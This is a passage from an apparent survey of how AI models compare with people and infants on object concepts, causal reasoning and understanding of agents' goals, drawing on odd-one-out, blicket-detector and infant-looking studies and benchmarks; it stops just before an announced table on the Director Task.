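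In a separate test, the models had to name the altered objects themselves. They used the made-up names least for familiar objects, often answering "chair" instead of "blomwich". Children likewise resist a second name for something they can already name.

### From odd-one-out choices to dimensions

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar and different. Psychologists often measure it with the *odd-one-out task*, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, leaving the pair she judges most similar.

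Much of this research uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. In an online study, 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about them. The objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so these choices cover only 0.44% of them. Researchers infer the rest by giving each object a weight on each of 66 dimensions. No weight is negative, and most are close to zero. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the dimensions, such as "food-related", "metallic or artificial" and "tubular".

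Suppose the triplet is a thermos flask, a lunchbox and a rolling pin, and only these three dimensions matter. The weights below are invented.

| | Food-related | Metallic or artificial | Tubular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lunchbox | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rolling pin | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

To get the similarity of two objects, we multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the results. The flask and the lunchbox have a similarity of 1.0 × 1.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0 = 2.0. The flask and the rolling pin have 1.5, and the lunchbox and the rolling pin have 0.6. If xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the lists of weights for the three objects, the probability that a person pairs i with j, and so picks k as the odd one out, is

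P(k is odd) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

For the rolling pin, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48 + 1.82) = 0.54. The lunchbox gets 0.33 and the flask 0.13. Deleting the "tubular" column raises the rolling pin's probability to 0.68. A system without this dimension would therefore usually make the same choice as people here.

Researchers find the real weights by starting with random numbers and adjusting them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The human weights predict about 64% of individual choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and people disagree too often for any method to do much better than 67%.

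In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues asked two models, both now long out of date, the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers then fitted weights to each model's choices.

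| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the weights predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects that fall into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

For the last row, a program assigned each of 1,112 objects to one of 18 categories, such as food or furniture, by finding the category whose average weights were closest to the object's own. Both models' choices clearly reflect human categories, although no categories appeared in the questions. The shared total of 66 dimensions is not evidence of a resemblance, because Du and colleagues kept 66 for the models so that the number would match the human set. A correlation of 0.4 is also a fairly low threshold.

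People relied more than the models on how things look. Their dimensions included red, white, black and tubular, which Du and colleagues list as unique to humans. It is unsurprising that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked these, since it received no pictures, but Gemini received pictures and still had no dimension for a particular colour. The models also divided some categories more finely than people did, for example with separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear.

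These dimensions describe a model's choices, and its internal representations may be organised differently. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL-7B, using 48 objects. Similarities based on the model's choices correlated at 0.70 with people's, while those based on its image embeddings correlated at 0.42. Much of the human-like structure in its choices therefore seems to come from the language model rather than the image encoder.

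Text alone can supply much of that structure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave written descriptions of the THINGS objects to LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model. Using the model's internal representations, they predicted 52.4% of people's choices.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was among the best predictors of agreement with people, while model size and training on pictures mattered little. But the questions contained only words, so training on pictures had little chance to help. Instruction tuning may also have made the models better at following the task, improving their performance rather than their competence.

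### Retraining vision models on human judgements

Vision encoders alone predict people's choices less well. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and found that dimensions shared by many models predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for dimensions specific to one model. This convergence among models is one reason to expect machines and people to share concepts, but it could also come from the human conditions under which all the data arose, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*.

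*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of where encoders go wrong. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several partner institutions tried to correct this in work published in *Nature* in November 2025. They couldn't just train the encoders on THINGS, because a large model memorises its few pictures and loses some of its earlier abilities. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method.

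1. *Make a teacher.* They froze SigLIP-So400m, a large model that matches pictures with text, and fitted a simple transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to its embeddings so that their similarities would predict the human choices. This teacher predicted 61.7% of the choices, close to the ceiling of 66.7%.
2. *Generate new judgements.* The teacher then judged millions of triplets drawn from about a million other photographs. A program had sorted the photographs into clusters, and each triplet had two from one cluster and one from another.
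3. *Train the students.* The researchers trained other encoders to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these triplets.

They tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table gives the range of scores across encoders.

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
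| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students can score higher than individual people because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The biggest gain was on broad categories. One encoder had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after training it placed them close to other animals.

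Some of this gain was to be expected, because the training triplets also contrasted one broad group with another. Results on other tasks are better evidence that the training improved the encoders. The encoders got better at classifying pictures from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on photographs that models tend to misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

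For triplets from a single category, the students still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model in 2025, scored about the same as or slightly higher than the better encoders did before training, but well below the students. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, since human judgement is also flawed.

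### Hierarchies in pictures and words

People also arrange kinds in hierarchies, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extracted such hierarchies from 13 models, most of them versions of CLIP. For each class, such as frogs or trucks, they averaged the embeddings of its pictures, written descriptions, or both. A program then repeatedly merged the two closest averages into a parent category until a single tree contained every class. The researchers compared the trees with three large human-made taxonomies.

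Image embeddings separated the classes much better, identifying an average of 74% of test pictures correctly, compared with 52% for text embeddings. The trees built from text were closer to the human taxonomies, but only by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this difference varied a lot from case to case. The comparison may also favour text slightly because people wrote the taxonomies in words.

More important for ontology identification, the two encoders of the same model produced clearly different trees, even though their training had matched pictures with text. In one tree built from pictures, for example, birds and deer shared a parent that the program named "avifaunal". A researcher who wants to know how such a model classifies animals could therefore get two different answers, one from each encoder.

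### Learning words from a child's recordings

All these models learned from far more pictures or text than a child ever encounters. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model like CLIP on 61 hours of head-camera recordings from one child, and it learned to connect some words with the objects they name.

Lin, Rust and colleagues, including Frank, tried this in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a Meta project, using 863 hours of recordings from many young children. They trained one model like CLIP and another that generates text. They then tested both on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using words from the models' own training data, and both performed near chance. When they trained the same designs on a roughly similar number of captioned photographs, the models performed nearly as well as the standard version of CLIP.

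This is probably because parents often talk about things the camera isn't showing. To measure this, Lin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the picture at that moment, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. On their scale, 0 means real pairs match no better than shuffled ones, and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's recordings 0.012.

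Children learn from their experience, so the models' failure doesn't prove that this experience contains too little information. A child can also follow a parent's gaze, pick up the cup and remember what happened a minute ago, while these models learned by pairing words with pictures from the same moment. Su and colleagues' video predictor, which also learned from head-camera recordings, had similar trouble with physics.

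### Boundaries and expectations

Suppose two systems rank a row of increasingly damaged daxes in the same order, from most to least like the original. One stops calling the object a dax once a third of it is gone, and the other once nine tenths are gone. Their similarity judgements have a perfect rank correlation, yet they disagree about the name for more than half of the row.

Tür and colleagues found a difference of this kind between people and models. After ten steps of removing an object's parts or deforming its shape, people's average rating was below 3, so they mostly rejected the name. Most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

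People were also stricter about invented objects than about familiar ones, rating them about two points lower by the last step, while the models' ratings hardly differed between the two. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of familiar kinds as having a nature that superficial changes don't alter, whereas models mostly track visual similarity. People may also be stricter about invented objects because they know a chair without arms is still a chair, but don't know which parts a dax needs.

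Some of the gap may come from a tendency to agree. When the researchers paired entirely different objects, Qwen2-VL still agreed on 6 to 30% of the pairs. They ran this check on only one model, so it is unclear how much this tendency affected the others. Either way, a model that matches people's similarity judgements on THINGS could still use a new word much more broadly than people do, because THINGS contains everyday objects and the task doesn't test where a category ends.

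The task also doesn't test whether a model knows what an object can do. A teapot is less like a compass than a ruler is, but someone who needs to draw a circle can trace around the teapot's base. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* reports tests of this knowledge in language models from 2023. GPT-4 chose the object that commonly goes with another, such as a ruler with a compass, 83% of the time, but chose a suitable substitute tool only 76% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73% and 59%. The gap was small for GPT-4, and newer models may have closed it, but the two questions clearly measure different things.

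Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained encoders that process one still picture at a time, so the encoders' higher scores on Levels don't show that they would predict a spill when someone turns over a cup of coffee.

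## Concepts of cause and effect

To predict a spill, a model has to know that tipping a cup makes the coffee run out. Causal understanding includes several abilities, and a model might have one without the others. A person can see one ball knock another away, and she can work out from a series of trials which switch controls a light. She can also judge something she can't observe, such as whether a ball that was hit would have gone into the pocket if the other ball had never touched it.

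### Seeing one thing launch another

In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed adults a shape that moved up to a second shape and stopped, at which point the second shape moved off. The adults said they saw the first shape push the second, though both were only patches of colour. Michotte called this impression *launching*. It disappeared if the second shape paused before it moved.

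In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble looked for the same impression in six-month-olds. Some babies watched a film of one brick launching another until they lost interest. Others watched a film in which the second brick paused before moving. Each group then saw its own film run backwards. This changes the direction of motion and the order in which the bricks move equally in both films, but if a baby saw the first brick push the second, it also swaps the pusher and the pushed. The babies who had watched the launching film regained more interest. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) cites this study among the evidence that infants represent the roles in an event before they have much vocabulary. The age is less certain, because Lisa Oakes and Leslie Cohen later used more complicated toys and found a response to causality at ten months but not at six.

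Since a video predictor doesn't lose interest as a baby does, a researcher could instead measure how much its embedding changes when a launching film is reversed, and compare this with the change when the film containing a pause is reversed. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2026) tests the simpler question of whether vision-language models can tell if a natural clip is running forwards or backwards. It uses the same clips that psychologists showed to people, and describes the models' grasp of time in video as weak. A good score wouldn't by itself show that a model has a concept of cause, since the model could have learned only that people rarely walk backwards. In the infant experiment, the film with the pause rules out this kind of explanation.

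### Which block is a blicket?

In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and makes a noise when somebody puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. A child watches a few trials and then says which blocks are blickets and how to make the machine stop or go.

Suppose that block A turns the machine on by itself and block B doesn't. The experimenter then puts both on together, twice, and the machine turns on each time. B is not a blicket, because A turns the machine on whether or not B is there, and B does nothing when A is absent. Someone who went by association would say that B probably is a blicket, since the machine was on in two of B's three trials. In a later experiment, Gopnik, Sobel and two colleagues compared this case with one in which B was always alone on the machine and turned it on two times out of three. B's association with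 the machine turning on is the same in both cases, but three- and four-year-olds were more likely to call B a blicket in the second.

*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) includes a harder puzzle for language models, with "undetermined" as a possible answer. A blue cube, a purple cube and a red cylinder together turn the machine on. The red cylinder and two other objects leave it off. The model must say whether the blue cube alone will turn the machine on. The machine was on both times the blue cube was placed on it, so a model relying on association would answer "yes". But if one blicket is enough to turn the machine on, the red cylinder can't be a blicket, because the machine stayed off with it. At least one of the cubes must be a blicket, but the puzzle doesn't give enough information to tell which, so the right answer is "undetermined".

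### Adults and GPT-5 at the same machine

Language models used to do badly at such tasks. *Imitation versus Innovation*, by Gopnik and two colleagues, reported in 2023 that they struggled to work out how the machine operated. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, by GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), found that models did well if any one blicket could turn the machine on, but badly if it needed two together. Adults have the same weakness, while preschool children readily learn the two-blicket rule.

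In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six language models chose which tests to run. Two of the four objects were "nexioms", a new word for blickets. To succeed, a person or model had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| | Any nexiom is enough | Both must be present |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
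| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

The "both" rule is harder for any learner, so the gap between the columns is poor evidence that models share a human bias. Suppose someone knows that two of the four objects are nexioms. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. She puts one object on the machine. If it turns on, the rule must be "any" and the object must be a nexiom, which leaves three hypotheses. Samiei and colleagues measure the information gained from a test in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of hypotheses before the test to hypotheses after it, so this result gives log₂(12/3) = 2 bits. If the machine stays off, nine hypotheses remain and the test gives only 0.42 bits. Under the "both" rule, a single object never turns the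 machine on, so every test of one object has the less informative result.

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the "both" rule, and in its successful trials it needed about as many tests (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the top human performers on this rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's 24 trials per rule are weaker evidence than that number suggests, because they covered only six arrangements, each run four times. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that language models can't discover a new causal rule by experiment.

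The adults' results depended on whether they chose the tests themselves. With the "both" rule, 69% of those who did identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. Part of the weakness psychologists had found in adults was therefore one of performance, in the sense used earlier.

Models sometimes follow the rules of causal inference more closely than people do. Suppose two blocks, A and B, each have a 50% chance of being a blicket, and one blicket is enough to turn on the machine. If the machine turns on with both blocks on it, the chance that B is a blicket rises to two in three. If we then learn that A is a blicket, the chance for B falls back to one in two, because A is enough to explain why the machine turned on. People usually lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 language models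 with people on 11 tasks with this structure, and most of the models didn't show this bias. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem hadn't mentioned, which is often sensible outside a laboratory. A model could therefore score better than people on these tasks and still be a poor match for the human concept of cause.

### What would have happened otherwise

In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, adults watched ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. Some said whether B had gone through, and others said whether it would have gone through if A had not been there. These questions are different from whether A launched B. If B was already rolling towards the gate and A only nudged it, a viewer sees a clear collision that made no difference to whether B went through.

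Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues gave this task and several others to five vision-language models in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but its newest models are GPT-4V from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from February 2024. They compared the models' answers with people's for each picture. In the table, R² is roughly the share of the variation in individual people's answers that a model's answers account for. The last column gives R² for the average of the people's answers instead of a model's.

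| Question | Closest model | R², model | R², average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tower of blocks stable? | GPT-4V | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| How responsible is one block for holding up the others? | GPT-4V | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Did ball B go through the gate? | Fuyu-8B | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Would B have gone through without A? | Fuyu-8B | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Did the blue figure help or hinder the red one? | Otter | 0.04 | 0.86 |
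| Would red have reached its goal without blue? | Claude 3 Opus | 0.03 | 0.69 |

People judged the towers correctly only 66% of the time, and GPT-4V was slightly better than chance. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to people in judging how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. But Fuyu and Claude rated every block 100 out of 100 for responsibility, and GPT-4V answered 100 to every counterfactual question about the balls.

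Two tasks were about psychology. In one, a blue figure pushed or pulled boxes while a red one tried to reach a star. Claude's answers about helping and hindering correlated weakly and negatively with people's. In the other, an astronaut crossed different terrains to collect packages, and the route suggested which terrains were tiring and which packages were worth having. No model's answers explained more than 4% of the variation in people's answers about the terrains, or 11% for the packages.

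I̶t would be a mistake to read all this as a lack of causal concepts.

The models received still pictures in which arrows represented motion, and most failed to identify which way the balls were moving, even though the prompt explained the arrows. Fuyu, whose answers about the balls were closest to people's, described every white background as pink, presumably because the prompt mentioned a pink gate. In the psychology tasks, GPT-4V had to answer with a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

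### Questions about real video

Newer tests use video. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) contains multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of sport, cooking and bicycle repair. Each of the 793 questions has two versions, which word the wrong answers differently and list the five options in a different order. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly.

| Question type | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
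|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what happened | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| Planning: how or why to do something | 84% | 69% | 54% |
| Counterfactual: what if something had been different | 77% | 49% | 47% |
| Hypothetical: what else could happen | 76% | 52% | 34% |
| Anticipation: what happens next | 84% | 45% | 37% |

The test conditions favoured people over the models. Foss and colleagues dropped questions on which the most common human answer was wrong. They also gave these two models only ten frames from clips that averaged 25 seconds, and turned off Gemini's reasoning. One frame every two or three seconds makes it hard to tell which way a climber is about to move.

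The counterfactual questions may also measure something other than counterfactual thinking. One question is whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away, and a model can answer it by spotting a second ball in the picture. Gemini scored 86% on the counterfactual questions that people found easy, close to people's 93%, but 55% on the easy anticipation questions, where people scored 94%.

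Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, tested more recent models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that September.

| Model | Put frames in order | Explain the mechanism | Predict the outcome | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 77% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 78% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 69% | 48% | 37% |
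| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 57% | 48% | 34% |

The newer models are much better at ordering frames and explaining what happened, and somewhat better at counterfactuals. GPT-6 Sol is no better than GPT-5.2 at prediction. There are only 119 counterfactual questions, and the top two models differ by six answers on them.

Peng and colleagues report no human scores on these questions, which makes a score of 50% hard to interpret. Some wrong options differ from the right one only in degree, such as whether an object stops before a mark or exactly at it. The rest of the clip shows the right answer to a prediction question, but no video shows the answer to a counterfactual one, such as what would have happened on cobbles instead of ice. The researchers had people check the questions, but a model that gives a different answer from the key could still occasionally be right.

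Training a model on counterfactual questions may not teach it to follow events. Fuyang Cui, a researcher at the University of Toronto, trained a small Qwen model only on questions about what a billiard ball in a video clip would do if its position or speed were different. The trained model failed to describe the original clip. It may have learned to answer without representing what the ball actually did, or it may have become bad at any other kind of question.

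### Testing a model that has read about the test

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) explains that the experimenters chose a new machine and new words, such as "blicket", which three-year-olds have never heard, so that nobody could rely on facts learned from other people, such as that a switch turns on a light. The blicket detector is no longer new for language models. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate training problems for AI models, can produce any number of blicket puzzles with answers.

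How much prior exposure to a test matters depends on what the model learned from it. If the model memorised a puzzle's answer, solving that puzzle is not evidence that it understands cause and effect. If it read the general rule that an experiment should change one thing at a time, the objection is weaker, because scientists also learn that rule from books. Prior exposure usually doesn't explain failures, since knowing the answers should raise a score. The exception is a changed version of a famous item, where the remembered answer is wrong, as with GPT-4o and the tapering bridge.

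Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think it very unlikely that their models had memorised the answers, because the human ratings are in separate files that someone would have had to match to the pictures. That seems reasonable for the pictures, but it doesn't address whether the models had learned from published descriptions of the experiments.

Samiei and colleagues changed the word to "nexiom" and excluded four people who had done such a task before. A new name helps only a little if the rest of the set-up stays the same, because a machine that responds to some of four objects is easy to recognise. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the structure so that the rule switches partway through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to detect the switch. They improved its accuracy with a written plan of investigation and a second model that checked for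 signs of a switch. But when the second model detected one, the program sent Claude a message that the rule appeared to have changed, which is much of what Claude was supposed to find out.

New items should also have unusual answers. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A blicket test whose answer is always "B is not a blicket" would favour a model whose training data often included that conclusion.

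A model can also answer questions about a video from general knowledge of how such scenes usually go, without using the video itself. Foss and colleagues removed about 39% of their questions because a text-only model could answer them, and Meta keeps the answers to the rest private. Even so, *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) found that 17 multimodal models made little use of the video when identifying causes, although they could perceive what it showed.

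Michotte's pause would make a good control here. A researcher could film two new clips in which one ball rolls up to another and the second moves off, immediately in one clip and after a second's delay in the other. The same short description would fit both clips, so a model that relied on what it had read would say in both cases that the first ball made the second move.

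## Concepts of agents and their goals

If one ball moves away before another reaches it, and turns whenever the other turns, most people see a chase instead of a push. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that adults readily describe plain moving triangles and circles this way. Treating something as an *agent* lets an observer make predictions that they couldn't make from physics alone. An agent usually takes an efficient route to its goal, and tries a new route if something blocks the old one. It also acts on what it has seen, so a woman who was out of the room when somebody moved her keys will look for them in the old place.

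A model can have related abilities without having a concept of agents and their goals. It may outline every human body in a picture and still fail to predict where the people are going. The concept doesn't require a human body either, since infants attribute goals to a box that seems to move by itself, according to studies cited in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021). A language model that has learned from many stories may write convincingly about beliefs and desires but be unable to tell from a video which drawer someone is about to open.

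### The same toy or the same path

A hand that reaches repeatedly for the same toy usually follows the same path. Amanda Woodward separated the toy from the path in a study published in 1998. Babies of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the hand took a new path to the ball, and in the other it took the old path to the bear.

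The babies looked longer at the reach to the left, whereas a baby who had registered only the movement should have looked longer at the reach to the right. The effect was weaker at five months, and nine-month-olds didn't show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that the babies may have connected the hand with the ball without understanding that the hand moved *in order to* get it. To test whether they understood this, a researcher has to vary whether the action makes sense as a way of reaching the goal.

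György Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues had already done this with animated balls, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995).

1. *Habituation.* A ball jumps over an obstacle and comes to rest beside another ball. The baby watches this until she loses interest.
2. *The change.* The researchers remove the obstacle.
3. *The old action.* The ball makes the same jump, over nothing.
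4. *The new action.* The ball goes straight to the other ball.

The jump is the familiar movement, but it is now a pointless detour. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, as did 9-month-olds in a later study. In a control experiment, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the beginning, so the jump had never served a purpose. Babies who watched this version didn't treat the later jump as odd.

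Infants can also infer a goal that they never see an agent achieve. In another of Csibra's animations, a small ball slips through a narrow gap and a big ball following it has to go round. When the researchers widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the long way. They seem to have understood the scene as a chase, although the big ball never caught the small one.

In Csibra's account, an infant who knows any two of the movement, the surroundings and the end state can work out the third by assuming that the movement is efficient. This doesn't require her to attribute beliefs or desires to the ball, and Csibra suggests that infants begin to do that only in their second year. A model could therefore pass both of these tests without any concept of people acting on what they have seen.

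### Helpers and hinderers

To recognise helping, an observer has to interpret one agent's action in terms of another agent's goal. Kiley Hamlin's 2007 study with a hill-climbing puppet seemed to show that infants do this and prefer the helper, but other researchers later suggested that the infants may have been responding to the climber's bounce instead.

The 37-laboratory replication, ManyBabies4, casts more doubt on the finding. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the effect is weaker or develops later than earlier work suggested, or does not exist. Hamlin took part in the project, so the result can't easily be attributed to sceptics who didn't know the method. However, the laboratories used videos instead of a live puppet show, and babies may respond less to videos.

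A baby might also recognize who helped but not care. The replication therefore counts more against an early preference for helpers than against an early understanding of helping. This means AI researchers can't use infants' choices as the standard for a test of helping, but they can still use adults' judgements, as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did in their test with the blue and red figures.

### Six animations for infants and networks

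The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) turns the infant studies into short films of simple shapes moving around a grid. Each item has eight familiarisation clips, which show how an agent behaves, followed by an expected or an unexpected ending. In the version of Woodward's study, a shape goes to the same one of two objects in all eight clips, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the unexpected ending, the shape takes its old path, which now leads to the other object. A model that has learned only the path will therefore predict the unexpected ending.

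Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings. A network therefore has to learn to predict what agents do, and its prediction error in the test serves as a measure of surprise. If the set had included unexpected endings with labels, a network could have learned to sort the two kinds by some superficial difference instead. The training episodes also present the elements needed for the test only separately. For example, in training an agent shows a consistent preference between two objects that are both right next to it. In the test the objects are further away, so a network has to combine what it has learned about preferences with what it has learned about navigation.

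In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then showed the films to 58 babies aged 11 months over Zoom, and to three small neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next action and one that predicted the next frame. The table shows the infants' looking beside the share of pairs that the same three kinds of network got right in Gandhi's paper, where guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the scores of a program that Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

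| What should be more surprising | Infants | Networks | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to a different object after the objects swap places | Looked longer | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| The original agent, rather than a new one, goes to a different object | Leaned the other way | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| An agent goes to a different object when it could reach its usual one, rather than when it couldn't | No difference | 74–82% | 99.7% |
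| An agent takes an inefficient path | Looked longer | 93–100% | 95–97% |
| A previously efficient agent, rather than an inefficient one, takes an inefficient path | No clear difference | 50–74% | 96.6% |
| An agent fetches a key that it doesn't need | No difference | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The networks had learned little except that agents take short paths to objects. One scored 26% on the first task, far below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which one it had preferred before. Their fairly good score on the key task also came from predicting that agents go straight to the object. When a barrier blocked the object in one of the two clips, so that the agent needed the key, the networks scored only 47–63%.

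Stojnic and colleagues conclude that infants have a comprehensive understanding of agents that the networks lack. The contrast on the first task supports part of this, but infants showed the predicted difference on only two of the six tasks. One of those two results was borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty, but a pilot study had found the same two effects. The researchers have reasonable explanations for the results on the other four tasks. For instance, the key was an unfamiliar tool, and the 21 babies whose interest had dropped by half during familiarisation did look longer when the agent fetched it needlessly. However, the researchers checked for that pattern only after seeing the results.

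This makes "as good as an infant" an awkward target. The Bayesian program passes all six tasks, so its results are closer to what the designers expected of infants than to what the infants they tested did.

The program also shows exactly what a concept of an agent could consist of. It assumes that an agent in state s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

where Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, the sum runs over all available actions, and β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose the ball in the detour study can reach its goal at a cost of 4 by going straight or 6 by jumping. With β = 1, the probability of a jump is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.12. If an obstacle blocks the straight path and jumping is the only option left, the probability is 1. The same movement is surprising in one setting and expected in the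 other. With β = 0, the agent moves at random, and a jump is as likely as a straight path even without the obstacle.

The program infers an agent's preference by counting its visits to each object. If the counts for two objects each start at one, then after eight visits to the ball and none to the other object, the program assigns a probability of 9/10 to the agent choosing the ball next. It starts separate counts for each new agent.

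Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote goals, preferences and efficiency into this program and gave it the positions of everything in the grid. Its scores show that these concepts are enough to solve the benchmark, but not that a network can learn them from video. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) later found that a video transformer matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks, though it still made errors of its own.

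The benchmark *AGENT* (2021) also tests whether a model expects agents to keep their goals and move efficiently. Its designers compared models with adults, and its training and test scenes resemble each other more than BIB's do. Neither benchmark seems to have become a regular test for the large models of 2025 and 2026, so these scores come from older models, and we can't tell from them whether a current video model would expect the hand to reach for the ball or the bear.

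### Triangles that coax and mock

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on another kind of animation, which psychologists made to study how people attribute intentions. In some of these films, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another. In others, one triangle chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. The models described what happened, and three other language models rated the descriptions.

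The models averaged 2.3 out of 5 for how much intention they described in the films of coaxing and mocking, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. They averaged 0.9 out of 3 for how well their descriptions fitted the films, compared with 1.7 for the adults.

The models were given a single picture with 16 stills from each clip of about 20 seconds, not the film itself, so the stills were more than a second apart. Coaxing depends on small movements and on who reacts to whom, so much of the evidence may have been missing. When Zhang and colleagues numbered the stills, five of the nine models described more intention in the coaxing films than in the chases, and more in the chases than in random drifting. None of the models showed this pattern when the stills were unnumbered.

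The researchers also reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, and the average scores hardly changed. This alone doesn't show that the models ignored time, because a chase played backwards still looks like a chase. But the roles are swapped, so the rating for fit should have fallen if the models had been following who did what to whom.

### What the director can see

Zhang and colleagues gave the same nine models the *Director Task*, in which someone has to follow instructions from a person with a different view. A model receives a picture of three blocks on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the largest block from the director but not from the model. The director asks for the largest block to be moved. The largest block the director can see is the medium one, so a model that moves the hidden block has used its own view instead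 of the director's.

The table gives the number of correct answers in 12 scenes for six of the models.

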